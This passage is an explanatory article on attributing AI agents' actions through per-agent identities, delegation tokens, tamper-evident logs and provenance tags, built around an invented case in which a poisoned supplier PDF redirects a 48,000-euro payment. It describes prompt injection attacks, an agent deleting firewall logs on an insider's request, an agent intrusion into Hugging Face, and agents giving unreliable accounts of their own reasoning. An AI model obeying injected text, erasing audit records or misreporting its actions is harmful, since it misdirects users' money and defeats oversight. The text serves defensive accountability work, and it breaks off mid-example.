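# Identities, tamper-evident logs and provenance tags for attributing the actions of AI agents

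## What has to be known to attribute an agent's action

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and acts through tools until its task ends. Agents now send messages, delete files and issue payments. When one of these actions goes wrong, someone has to attribute it, which means establishing which agent took it, under whose authority, and which inputs caused it. Attribution depends on records that someone chose to keep beforehand: a separate identity for each agent and tool, a log that makes later changes detectable, and tags that follow data from its source into the agent's actions.

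### The agent loop

A language model relies on other code to carry out its actions. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, the model emits a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, other code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. A tool call consists of one such request and its result. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle for OpenAI's programming agent. The agent assembles a prompt from standing instructions and the user's request and sends it to the model. If the model responds with a tool call, the agent carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model produces a message for the user, which may be after hundreds of tool calls.

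The model can affect the world only through the code around it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls this code the harness and says that audit evidence is produced or lost there.

The loop also puts text from different sources into one prompt. Codex marks each item with a role that indicates how much weight it should carry, but a role is only a signal to the model, and text from a stranger's document can still influence what the model does next. In a prompt injection, someone exploits this by placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of attacks on a payment protocol for agents, calls the injection direct when the user supplies it and indirect when it arrives in outside content, such as a document or another agent's message.

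### A payment to the wrong account

An invented case will serve as the running example. Dana works in a company's accounts department and has a procurement agent, P.

1. Dana asks P to pay the approved invoices.
2. P delegates the reading of supplier mail to a sub-agent, R.
3. R opens a PDF that appears to come from a supplier. The file contains a new bank account number and an instruction to treat it as the supplier's current one.
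4. R passes the new number to P in a summary of the mail.
5. P requests a payment of 48,000 euros to that account, the harness sends the request, and the bank carries it out.

Dana approved the invoice and the amount. Nobody approved the account.

Redirecting payments by altering invoices is an old fraud. ICAEW's *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* (2026), from the accountancy body, describes an Australian construction firm that paid AU$900,000 in 2024 on an invoice from a supplier's genuine email address. Criminals had broken into the supplier's system and changed the account details, and the firm's bank recovered most of the money. People read that invoice, but *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents, describes a version in which an AI assistant reads the invoice and hidden text swaps the supplier's account number for the attacker's. *AutoDojo* (2026) includes a similar test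 task, in which the user asks an agent to pay a bill and text inside the bill redirects the money.

Such attacks can be simple. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), human testers wrote a short, plausible invoice with the malicious instruction at the bottom. On one banking task, this invoice worked against all four models the testers had targeted. It also worked against Claude Opus 4.7, a since-superseded Anthropic model that often resisted more elaborate prompts invoking false authority.

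### What a service-account log leaves open

Suppose the company runs P under a service account, meaning an account for software and not for a person. The next day the payment system's log contains one relevant line:

`14:07:31 svc-procurement create_payment EUR 48000 OK`

The line is accurate. But if a stock-ordering agent and an old nightly script use the same account, it does not establish that P made the payment, and it contains nothing about Dana or R. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists three ways in which an organisation can find the agent at fault and still fail to reach anyone accountable for it. The agent may use a service account that several principals share or that has no link to any. It may serve several people while nobody records whose task it was doing. Or the identity system may never have tied the agent to an owner. (A principal is a person, organisation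 or program that can hold authority and that a record can name as acting.)

Lending Dana's own login to P would be worse. A credential is data that lets a principal prove its identity or authority. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that when an agent acts with a person's credential, every later log looks the same as if the person had acted. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), services often log agents' calls as if the person had made them.

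A log leaves out more when one agent delegates to another. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that hands a task to a second agent, which then fetches sensitive data from an outside service. The log shows the second agent's call but omits the first agent's part in it. Dana's log has the same defect, since it records the account that sent the payment but not R, which read the poisoned file.

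*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for authenticated calls that nobody can tie to a task a human authorised. How common this gap is remains uncertain. The paper cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. It concludes that, if the survey is representative, accountability is missing in roughly three quarters of deployments. That goes too far, because an organisation that can trace actions in most of its environments, but not all, also falls outside the 28%.

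The log line also doesn't record why P chose that account. With an ordinary payment script, an investigator could read the code and find the rule that picked the number. P has no such rule, because a model generated the number in response to a long prompt. If the harness did not keep the prompt, the explanation is lost, and running P again may not recover it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other security agencies and published in May 2026, warns that agents may act differently even on prompts that appear identical. Agents' own logs don't reliably supply the missing information either. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test in which researchers replayed existing agent logs through a program that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps.

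### Three questions, three records

The investigator of Dana's payment has three things to find out, and each calls for its own record.

| Question | Answer in Dana's case | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted, and for whom? | P paid, on a task from Dana; R read the mail, on a task from P | A non-human identity for each agent and tool, and a delegation chain |
| What did the agent do, and has anyone altered the record? | One payment of 48,000 euros to the new account; no later change to the entry | A tamper-evident log |
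| Which input led to the action? | The PDF, by way of R's summary | Provenance tags |

A non-human identity is an identity that an organisation issues to software. A delegation chain lists, in order, the principals through which authority passed, here from Dana to P to R. A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect later changes to it but does not prevent them. A provenance tag is a label on data that records the data's source and how far the organisation trusts that source.

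If one of these is missing, the others can mislead. Identities and an intact log without tags would show only that P, acting for Dana, paid a stranger, and suspicion would fall on Dana or whoever built P. If there were tags but anyone could edit the log, a dishonest employee could retag the account number as Dana's own entry.

The question about inputs is the hardest because it concerns cause. A log can record that R sent P a summary but, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains, not whether the outcome would have been different without it. Somebody has to infer that, for instance by running the task again without the PDF. Asking P why it paid is a poor substitute. The paper ranks an agent's reports about itself as the weakest kind of evidence, since a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored item it never mentions.

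### Attribution and legal responsibility

If all the records exist and agree, the investigator can show that Dana gave the task, that P paid and that the number came from the PDF. The records alone don't settle who bears the loss. The company let an agent accept new bank details without a phone call to the supplier, the supplier may have lost control of its mailbox, and a software firm may have sold P as safe for the job. Contracts and courts decide this, with the records as evidence.

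The literature uses "responsibility" loosely. Nian and colleagues define accountability as an auditor's ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility for violations, but the responsible party in their scheme is a component or a chain of components. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) draws a sharper line, leaving both intent and legal responsibility outside its verdict. In its worked example, a firm promises that a person approves every external email, and the agent's chat window logs a confirmation under a user's name. That entry proves only that an event occurred in the interface. Even a properly signed approval would not show what the user understood.

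### Hashes, signatures, certificates and tokens

The records depend on a few cryptographic tools, including the hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from data of any length. Changing one character of the data changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the company's systems stored the hash of the PDF when R opened it, an investigator could later prove that the file in evidence is the file R read. The proof fails if someone can replace both the file and the stored hash, so it matters where the hash is kept. Log designs also use hashes to form a chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the previous entry.

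A signer computes a digital signature from the data with a private key, which stays secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this data. A certificate is a statement that the public key belongs to a named party, signed by an issuer the checker already trusts.

A bearer token is a string that a service accepts from whoever presents it. Unlike a certificate, which requires P to prove on each connection that it holds the private key without sending the key, a bearer token is itself sent, and anyone who copies it can act as P until it expires. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that attackers steal keys and tokens when organisations leave them unchanged for long periods, share them among agents or protect them poorly. A log entry under P's token is therefore evidence that the token was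 used, but not necessarily by P.

None of these tools checks whether the signed content is sensible, so P's signature on the 48,000-euro order would still verify. *Whispers of Wealth* makes the same point about Google's payment protocol for agents, in which signed mandates protect the execution of a purchase but not the reasoning that produced the mandate. An injection at the reasoning stage results in a payment that is cryptographically valid but contrary to what the user wanted.

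### Who might falsify or withhold a record

An outside attacker controls whatever reaches the agent as input, here the PDF and the email around it. The attacker cannot rewrite the company's log without breaking in, but may not need to. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in its workflow, inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments. These actions run under a trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate, and their entries are genuine even though the attribution they suggest is wrong.

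The agent can affect any record that it writes or has permission to change, including its summaries, its stated reasons and often its own action log, and it needs no motive to do so. In another of the Directorate's scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The guidance recommends that operators deny agents write access to logs and require human approval for any request to delete audit records.

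An administrator also has access to the machines, the log database, usually the clock, and any signing key stored on a machine they control. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a separate component that signs each call an agent makes with a credential, and writes a record of the call with a key that the agent never holds. An administrator can still switch the component off, but this leaves a provable gap in the signed heartbeat it regularly emits. Actions that need no credential, such as edits to local files, enter the record only if the agent's own runtime reports them, and the component labels them as reported by the runtime.

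The operating company can do everything its administrators can, and it also decides what to record, how long to keep it and what to hand over. According to *Five Primitives*, the basic defect of conventional logs is that the party whose behaviour is in question writes, stores and displays the record. Signing the log with the company's own keys does not fix this, because the company can drop an entry and sign the rest. In one of Zhao's constructed cases, an agent's log passes every check and lists three emails, but the mail gateway, a separate component through which all outgoing mail must pass, lists four. Either the agent or a person might have sent the extra email, and the signed log cannot show which.

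Records held by others are harder for the company to falsify, but the company may not be able to get them. Dana's bank has the payment order, and the firm that hosts P's language model may have the prompts. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem from the victim's side. The affected service sees the harmful actions and the model vendor holds logs linked to customer accounts, but neither can identify the agent's operator alone. In 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its own evaluations. The attack was attributed only when the two investigations were connected.

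### What official bodies ask for

The May 2026 guidance lists accountability as one of five categories of risk, alongside privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, and structure. Its reasons closely match Dana's case. Agents may start sub-agents and extend delegation chains without the operator seeing it, and long reasoning chains produce logs so large and repetitive that the useful entries are hard to extract. In the guidance's example, several agents jointly approve payments, and after an error nobody can tell from the fragmented logs which agent or design choice caused it. The six agencies make non-binding recommendations that developers build each agent as a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates, keep unified audit logs of exchanges between agents, and record which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved.

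In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper for a possible demonstration project and invited comments until 2 April. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) limits the project to agents inside an enterprise and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Within that scope, it covers all the records in Dana's case: links between users and the agents that act for them, links between actions and non-human identities, and the provenance of prompts and input data.

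The paper sets no requirements on the difficult points, but asks how to ensure that agents log their actions and intent in a "tamper-proof and verifiable manner", and how to bind those actions to human authorisation so that nobody can later deny them. The first question asks for too much, because Zhao counts proof that a log is tamper-proof among the things no audit can deliver. It also puts the log in the wrong place, because the agent is best placed to tamper with a log it keeps about itself. The paper leaves open even the starting point, which is what information an agent's identity must contain and whether that identity should last for one task or persist.

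## Giving each agent and tool its own identity

Dana's company wants its payment log to show P instead of `svc-procurement`, so it has to issue P an identity. It first has to decide whether "P" means the language model, the deployed program with its standing instructions, one running copy of that program, or a single session in which a copy works on Dana's request. The same question comes up for R, because P starts it for one job and it stops running afterwards.

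### Choosing what to identify

Giving identities to smaller units lets an investigator tell more cases apart, but the company then has more identities to manage. The counts below assume a company with 12 agents, five running copies of each, 200 tasks a day per copy and three sub-agents per task.

| Unit with its own identity | What an investigator can tell apart | Identities to manage |
|---|---|---|
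| Model | Almost nothing, since P, R and other companies' agents may all use the same model | None for the company |
| Deployment | P from the stock-ordering agent and the nightly script | 12 |
| Running instance | The copy of P that sent the payment from the other four | 60 |
| Session | Dana's task from a colleague's task on the same copy | 12,000 a day |
| Sub-agent | R's reading of the mail from P's payment | 36,000 more a day |

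Software can issue credentials this quickly, but people still have to decide what each identity may do and, months later, work out which agent or tool it belonged to.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers for individual instances of AI systems, such as a single chat session. Current engineering drafts let whoever issues an identity decide whether it covers one instance or many. *Workload Identifier* (Rosomakho and Salowey, 2026) defines a naming format for workloads, meaning software that runs for a specific purpose. A name may refer to one instance, or to many if the organisation intends to treat them as the same workload for authentication, authorisation and auditing. Sharing a name is a poor choice for payments, because one copy of P might run on a compromised machine while the other four are sound.

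At a July 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, Karthik Rampalli described sub-agents that act with the credentials of the agent that started them. According to the IETF minutes, every request then appears to the receiving service to come from the parent. If R worked this way, the mail server would log P as the reader of the supplier's email. One participant asked how agents could share a credential if each use requires proof of holding a private key. They can if both run in one process that holds the key, so R needs its own key, stored where P's code cannot reach it.

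Agents also share credentials because, as Carleton (2026) observes in *Workload Authorization Grant*, the person who creates an agent usually lacks the authority to set up credentials at the services it will use. Nobody issues the agent its own, so all the agents in an installation end up sharing one. In Carleton's exploratory design, the platform that hosts the agents vouches for each of them. The customer's administrator registers the platform's issuer once with each service. The service then accepts any agent for which that issuer has signed a short-lived statement, even an agent that is new to it. For 12 agents and ten services, the customer would make ten registrations instead of managing up to 120 credentials. But each service would rely entirely on the platform to identify the agent correctly.

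### A stable identifier or one per task

An identifier can last as long as the agent or change with each task. The NIST concept paper left this open, but *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) requires each agent to have exactly one identifier, which must stay the same for the lifetime of the identity because permissions, delegation and audit records all refer to it. The draft applies existing standards to agents and defines no new protocol. *Assembly Required*, written for IDPro by one of the draft's co-authors, describes the field's problem as an "assembly gap" rather than a gap in standards.

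With a stable identifier, an investigator can collect everything P did this year, and an administrator can write P's permissions once. But the identifier doesn't distinguish Dana's task from a colleague's. A new identifier for each task would, but nobody can write permissions in advance for an identifier that doesn't exist yet, and an investigator would need a list linking each task's identifier to P to see patterns across tasks. Using a stable identifier and recording a separate task number in each log entry avoids the problems of both approaches. Kasselman and colleagues require a transaction or request number in audit records.

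Under the rule of exactly one identifier, if the company names each copy of P, it has to record the deployment elsewhere, for instance as an extra attribute in the credential. It could instead put both into one name, such as `/agent/procurement/instance/0417`, and have the payment tool accept anything that begins with `/agent/procurement`. However, Rosomakho and Salowey advise against matching on part of a name unless a policy explicitly provides for it, because it can authorise the wrong workload.

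The company also has to decide whether P keeps the same identity after an update. One of Rosomakho and Salowey's example names contains a hash of the workload's code, so every release would get a new name. For an agent, the hash would also have to cover its standing instructions and choice of model, since changing either can change what the agent does even when the code stays the same.

Some IETF participants doubt that agents are workloads. According to the IETF minutes of the July meeting, one asked to separate the two concepts, and another opposed the draft at that stage because it conflated definitions. The objection has some force because a workload identity attaches to running software, and a platform may run many agents in one process, each with its own instructions and memory. An identity for the process would then identify the platform but none of the agents. The IETF's group on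 workload identity, WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), nevertheless adopted the draft. By September 2026 it had replaced Kasselman and colleagues' text with a group version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims.

### Names for P, R and the payment tool

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a widely deployed identity system for software, and its names fit the WIMSE format. Dana's company might issue these:

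```
spiffe://corp.example/agent/procurement      (P)
spiffe://corp.example/agent/mail-reader      (R)
spiffe://corp.example/tool/payments          (the payment tool)
```

The part after the double slash is the trust domain, which is a group of systems under common security rules. The rest identifies the workload within that domain. The payment tool has a name so that P can check where it is sending the order, and so that the log can record which tool received it.

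Descriptive names like these help an auditor, though they may expose internal details to outsiders. Carleton prefers opaque identifiers that stay the same when someone renames the agent and that the platform never reassigns. If the company retired P and gave its name to a new agent, last year's payments would appear to belong to the new agent. Rosomakho and Salowey warn that the new agent could also inherit the old one's privileges.

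Any program can write a name in plain text, so the name alone does not prove identity. A service may rely on the name only if it arrives in a credential that the service has verified.

### Issuing, renewing and retiring credentials

In the SPIFFE and WIMSE model, the company could issue P's credential as follows.

1. An administrator enters P in a registry with its owner, its identifier and the conditions it must meet, such as the machines and the software version it runs on.
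2. When P starts, an issuing service gathers evidence about the program and its environment and checks it against those conditions. The evidence may come from the cloud platform, from measurements of the software or from security hardware.
3. If the check succeeds, the issuing service signs a credential that binds P's identifier to a public key and has an expiry time. The credential can be a certificate or a signed token, which WIMSE calls a Workload Identity Token.
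4. Before the credential expires, P obtains a new one and the issuing service repeats the check. The identifier stays the same.
5. When the company retires P, the issuing service stops renewing the credential.

Kasselman and colleagues leave the choice of evidence in step 2 open, though they note that a risky deployment may need several independent signals. Even strong evidence shows only which software is running and where, so it would not reveal that R has just read a poisoned PDF. The format in step 3 also matters, because SPIFFE offers both key-bound credentials and a bearer token, which a thief could copy and use.

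The model suits software that a company builds and runs itself. It fits bought or rented agents much less well, as Yaron Sheffer pointed out in a June 2026 review quoted by Bu (2026) in a reply on the WIMSE mailing list. The company may be unable to inspect such an agent, install credentials in it or control when its identity ends. If R came from a vendor, the company might have to trust the vendor about what was running under R's name.

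An agent whose credentials are no longer renewed keeps its access until the existing ones expire. In Carleton's example, the platform's signed statement about an agent is valid for 300 seconds. The agent exchanges it for an access token, which it uses to call the service. If access tokens last an hour, an agent that receives a statement just before retirement can exchange it just before it expires and keep acting for another hour. Revoking access sooner requires sending a message to every service that accepts the token, and Kasselman and colleagues require services that receive one to stop using cached tokens and permissions. But Carleton notes that there is not yet a signal for telling a service that an identifier has been permanently retired.

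An investigator may need an agent's identifier long after the agent is retired. Sheffer objected that the draft covered how credentials are issued and renewed, but not how they end. He also asked how long, and in which registry, an organisation should keep retired identifiers for investigators to look up. The July 2026 version still covers only first issue and renewal, and it sets no retention period for identifiers. Dana's company should therefore mark P's registry entry as retired rather than delete it, and keep it for at least as long as any log that mentions P.

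The registry must also match the agents that are running. Short-lived credentials make this easier to check, because agents have to renew them regularly with the issuing service, which logs each renewal. If the log shows repeated renewals for an identifier that isn't in the registry, someone has started an agent without registering it. If a registered agent has not renewed for a month, someone may have retired it and forgotten to update the registry. Agents that run on a person's login or a permanent key don't appear in this log, since they never contact the issuing service. To find them, the company has to search the access logs of the services they use.

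### Keeping credentials away from the model

Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the language model access to the agent's credentials, a rule that Sheffer had asked for in the June review. They do so because, in the agent loop, anything in the prompt can reappear in the model's output, and strangers write part of the prompt. If R's prompt contained the mailbox password, the PDF could have included an instruction for R to put it in a reply to the supplier.

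The model does not need the credential, because the harness can add the authentication after the model requests the payment. Bu recommends going further and putting keys and signing behind a separate component that receives only a narrow request and can refuse it. The component would still sign a payment to the wrong account unless one of its rules forbade it.

Many tools still rely on static API keys, which are bearer tokens that stay the same until someone replaces them. Kasselman and colleagues call them unsuitable for agent identity because they carry no identity, aren't cryptographically tied to the holder, usually last a long time and are hard to replace. If a company gave each agent a different key and recorded which agent got which, the service could identify the agent that was given the key, but not the program that used it.

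The practice appears to be common among tools built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. IAMDevBox, in *IETF AIMS*, reports an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on static API keys and 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for granting limited access to a service. The analysis counted each server equally, regardless of how much it is used, so the figures don't show what share of agents' calls depends on static keys.

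### Authenticating the connection or the request

P can use its key to authenticate either its connection to the payment tool or each request it sends. TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, normally requires only the server to present a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client and server both present certificates when the connection opens, and each proves that it holds the matching private key. The payment tool can then attribute to P everything that arrives over the connection.

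This works well if they connect directly. But many companies route traffic through gateways, proxies or load balancers that end one TLS connection and open another. The payment tool then authenticates the gateway, and it receives P's name only if the gateway passes it on.

Mutual TLS also does not provide non-repudiation, meaning proof that would stop the company from denying the request later. P's signature covers the opening exchange, but keys shared by P and the tool protect the payment order itself. Nobody else has those keys, so the tool can be confident that the order came from P, but it can't prove this to an outsider because it could have produced the same message itself. If the company and the tool's operator disagreed about the account number, each would have only its own log as evidence.

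Signing each request solves part of this. WIMSE defines two ways to do it.

- With a proof token, P signs a small token for one request, using the private key that matches its identity token. The proof token contains the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the identity token.
- With HTTP Message Signatures, P signs parts of the web request itself, including the method, the path, a hash of the body and the identity token.

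The proof token and the HTTP signature can both pass through a gateway intact, but they prove different things about Dana's payment. Kasselman and colleagues do not list a hash of the request body among a proof token's contents, so a stored token would show that P authenticated a call to the payment tool but might not show the amount or the account. The HTTP signature covers the amount and the account if they are in the body. In September 2026, contributors to the IETF mailing list were still discussing how to bind an authorised call to its exact arguments.

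Someone who captures a signed request may be able to send it again, so the receiver has to check the expiry time, the intended recipient and whether it has already accepted the request's unique number. The July IETF minutes describe an attack on responses, in which someone attaches a genuine signed response to an unrelated request. This could make a failed payment appear successful. The remedy is to copy a one-time value from the request into the response's signature. However, signing responses is optional, and when a participant asked whether an attacker could strip the signature, Sheffer replied that this depended on the deployment's configuration.

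The HTTP signature draft is close to completion. The WIMSE group was holding its last call on the text in late August 2026, according to the IETF list. The proof token draft had reached version 02 by then.

P's credential expires soon after the payment, so the signature is useful in a later dispute only if the tool's operator has stored the full request, the signature, the identity token, the issuer's public key and reliable evidence of the time. The signature would then be strong evidence against the company, which issued P's identity. It would be weaker evidence in a dispute within the company, because an administrator who controls the issuing service could create a second credential in P's name.

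For payments, the company should use both methods, with mutual TLS to protect each connection and HTTP signatures to preserve what P asked for.

### Hijacked agents and substituted models

An agent that follows an injected instruction still produces valid signatures, and an impostor can be just as hard to notice. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that detection tools tuned to normal behaviour may miss an attacker using a trusted agent's identity until a confirmed anomaly appears.

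P's certificate also doesn't identify the language model that generates P's decisions. The harness usually sends the prompt to a model on someone else's computers, and the provider could replace that model with a cheaper one. An investigator would want to know which model was used, since models differ in how well they resist injected instructions.

Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, tested a way to identify an agent's model from outside. They asked the agent to copy an awkward string exactly into a tool's argument, such as an identifier containing an invisible character. Models differ in how they split text into units called tokens, and some strings lead some models to produce malformed output. A strict parser rejects the output and returns an error, and the model tries again. They used both the first result and the order of the repairs as a fingerprint. For example, Llama-3-8B often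 cut the string short and failed again, while the larger Llama-3-70B more often inserted the correct escape code.

For each candidate model M, they estimated the probability of the observed behaviour:

```
P(trace | M) = P(E | M) × P(r1 | E, M) × P(r2 | r1, E, M) × ...
```

E is the result of the first attempt, and r1, r2 and so on are the successive repairs. Each repair's probability depends on the one before it. The method sums the logarithms of these probabilities over many strings, scaled so that long series of repairs do not dominate, and selects the model with the highest total.

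The experiment tested GPT-4o and five possible substitutes that were instructed to claim to be GPT-4o: two Llama-3 models, two Qwen-2.5 models and one Mistral model. It used 100 test strings, half to learn each model's typical behaviour and half for testing. The method identified the right model in 96.0% of cases with 50 strings per trial, 92.8% with ten and 65.2% with one. A classifier based on writing style was right in 29.6% of cases. The method needed the repairs to tell related models apart, since the first result alone did no better than chance on two models from the same family.

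The 96.0% figure applies to favourable conditions. The method always picks one of the six models it has profiled, so it would misidentify any other model. All six date from 2024, and newer models may make too few formatting errors to leave a fingerprint. Zhao and colleagues also assumed that the parser and retry logic stayed fixed. They acknowledge that software that cleans up the model's output before it reaches the tool could partly hide the signal. A dishonest provider that runs the whole agent could add such software.

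A positive result from the test would justify asking the provider for its records, but it wouldn't prove a substitution. The test misidentified the genuine GPT-4o in 2% of trials. If 100 of 10,000 providers had substituted a model, a test with that error rate would wrongly flag about 198 honest providers and correctly flag at most 100 dishonest ones.

Timing also makes it harder to investigate a past incident. The auditor has to send test strings to a live agent. The answers indicate which model is running during the test, but they can't establish which one chose the account for Dana's payment the week before.

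## Recording on whose authority each call was made

Once P has its own identity, the payment tool can log P's calls under P's name. But P works for everyone in the accounts department and may also run jobs on a schedule, so its name alone doesn't connect the payment to Dana. The company can connect them by having P present a token that identifies both P and Dana.

### Acting as Dana and acting for Dana

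P could use Dana's authority in two ways. Under impersonation, P presents a token that identifies only Dana. Under delegation, the token identifies Dana as the person whose rights P is using, and P as the agent using them. The payment tool's log line for the same payment would differ:

```
impersonation  14:07:31 sub=dana create_payment EUR 48000 OK
delegation     14:07:31 sub=dana act=agent/procurement create_payment EUR 48000 OK
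```

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), which the IETF published as RFC 8693, defines both terms. Impersonation has the same defect as lending Dana's login to P, because the service cannot distinguish the program from the user. Another part of the identity system may have information about the impersonation, but the standard doesn't require this. If nobody logged how P obtained its token, the investigator would have nothing to link the call to P.

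In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argued for delegation credentials because a service needs to verify which person an agent acts for and within what limits, and proof of the agent's identity alone doesn't show either. Their design adds two tokens to the user's ordinary identity token. One describes the agent, and the other links the agent to the user and limits what it may do. Under RFC 8693, a single token can identify both the user and the agent.

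### Token exchange from Dana to the bank connector

An authorisation server issues tokens after checking who is asking and what they may do. In token exchange, a program sends this server a token it already holds, called the subject token, and receives a new one for its next call. The program can also send an actor token, which represents the program itself. Without an actor token, the server can issue a token only for impersonation, not for delegation. Even with one, the server decides whether the new token identifies the actor, so Dana's company has to configure the server to include the actor's identity and test that it does.

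Each token below is a signed list of named fields. The subject (`sub`) is the person whose authority the program uses, and the actor (`act`) is the program. The audience (`aud`) is the service that should accept the token, `scope` is what the token permits, `exp` is its expiry time and `jti` is its identifier. The example uses short names and clock times, but real tokens contain full identifiers and give times as a count of seconds.

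```
A  Dana signs in and authorises P
{ "sub": "dana", "may_act": { "sub": "agent/procurement" },
  "aud": "auth.corp.example", "scope": "mail.read payments.create",
  "exp": "15:00:00", "jti": "A-501" }

B  P calls R
{ "sub": "dana", "act": { "sub": "agent/procurement" },
  "may_act": { "sub": "agent/mail-reader" },
  "aud": "agent/mail-reader", "scope": "mail.read",
  "exp": "14:10:00", "jti": "B-502" }

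C  R calls the mail tool
{ "sub": "dana", "act": { "sub": "agent/mail-reader",
                          "act": { "sub": "agent/procurement" } },
  "aud": "tool/mail", "scope": "mail.read",
  "exp": "14:08:00", "jti": "C-503" }

D  P calls the payment tool
{ "sub": "dana", "act": { "sub": "agent/procurement" },
  "may_act": { "sub": "tool/payments" },
  "aud": "tool/payments", "scope": "payments.create",
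  "exp": "14:12:00", "jti": "D-504" }

E  The payment tool calls the bank connector
{ "sub": "dana", "act": { "sub": "tool/payments",
                          "act": { "sub": "agent/procurement" } },
  "aud": "service/bank-connector", "scope": "payments.create",
  "exp": "14:08:30", "jti": "E-505" }
```

P exchanged token A once for B and once for D. R exchanged B for C, and the payment tool exchanged D for E, which it used to call the service that sends orders to the bank. The `may_act` field identifies who may act for Dana next, so the server can refuse anyone else.

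R is missing from D and E, although its summary supplied the account number. The chain records how authority passed to the payment tool, and R had no authority over payments. R influenced the payment only through text, and a delegation chain doesn't record that kind of influence.

The new tokens also don't contain the identifiers of the old ones. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between input and output, so revoking A doesn't automatically revoke D. Only the authorisation server's log can therefore connect D-504 to A-501, and the company has to make sure that the server records both. The company also has to require tokens to include `jti`, because the standard leaves their contents largely open.

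### What an earlier actor in the chain proves

In token E, the outermost actor is the payment tool, and P is nested inside as an earlier actor. RFC 8693 calls earlier actors "informational only" and forbids services from using them in access decisions. The bank connector may therefore refuse the call because of Dana or the payment tool, but not because of P.

P's entry is weaker evidence than it looks, because the authorisation server signed the whole token and P signed nothing in it. The entry is the server's account of an earlier step. If the server received a token issued by an earlier server, it may only be repeating what that earlier server wrote. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) warns that a server that copies a chain without validating it makes unverified claims look verified by signing the token that contains them. The March version of the draft requires a server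 to check every earlier actor before passing the chain on.

### An identity for a single tool call

D-504 identifies a token, and P can use the same token for several payments until 14:12. To identify one payment, the log also needs a transaction identifier and a record of the transaction's details that nobody can change unnoticed.

Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, specify a short-lived token that provides both. When a request arrives at the edge of a company's systems, the receiving service exchanges the access token for a transaction token. Every service behind it receives that token and passes it on unchanged. If the payment tool used one in place of token E, it might look like this:

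```
{ "txn": "9c41-0412", "sub": "dana", "req_wl": "tool/payments",
  "aud": "corp.example", "scope": "payments.create",
  "iat": "14:07:29", "exp": "14:09:29",
  "tctx": { "action": "pay", "invoice": "INV-2217",
            "amount": "48000 EUR", "account": "...7731" } }
```

In a transaction token, the `txn` field identifies the transaction, `req_wl` identifies the service that requested the token, and `tctx` holds the details that must stay the same throughout. Kasselman and colleagues describe the attack these tokens should stop, in which someone finds an access token in a log or crash dump and uses it to request a larger amount. The bank connector can compare the order with the amount and account signed in the transaction token.

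This protects the details only after the token service has signed them. The service may take them from whoever requests the token, in which case it would have signed the fraudster's account number if P had requested a token containing it.

A transaction identifier doesn't automatically single out one call either, because a service might accept the same token twice. Tulshibagwale and colleagues suggest that a service can store each `txn` value it has seen and refuse repeats. They add that this may not be feasible when several copies of a service share no memory. The tokens should also last minutes at most, so a long agent task will produce many of them. The company can link these through the separate task number recommended earlier for each log entry. A useful entry for the payment would then be:

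`14:07:31 task=T-88 txn=9c41-0412 jti=D-504 sub=dana act=agent/procurement details=sha256:5e1f... create_payment OK`

The draft forbids services to log complete transaction tokens, because someone who reads the log could replay a token or find personal data in it. A service may log a hash of the token, or its contents without the signature. Unsigned contents prove little on their own, since anyone with access to the log could have written them. An investigator would have to match the hash against the token service's record of issued tokens, so the company needs to keep that record as long as it keeps the payment log.

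### Adding agents to transaction tokens

The transaction token above identifies Dana and the payment tool but not P, because the draft has no required field for an agent. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adds an `agentic_ctx` block that records the agent that started the chain, the agent now acting, and the number of agents so far. To keep the block current, each agent should obtain a replacement token before it calls the next service. If R skips this step, its call lists P as the current agent.

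Raut's draft uses the `act` field differently from RFC 8693. For R's call to the mail tool, the relevant fields would be:

```
RFC 8693:  "act": { "sub": "agent/mail-reader",
                    "act": { "sub": "agent/procurement" } }

Raut:      "act": { "sub": "agent/procurement" },
           "agentic_ctx": { "originator": "agent/procurement",
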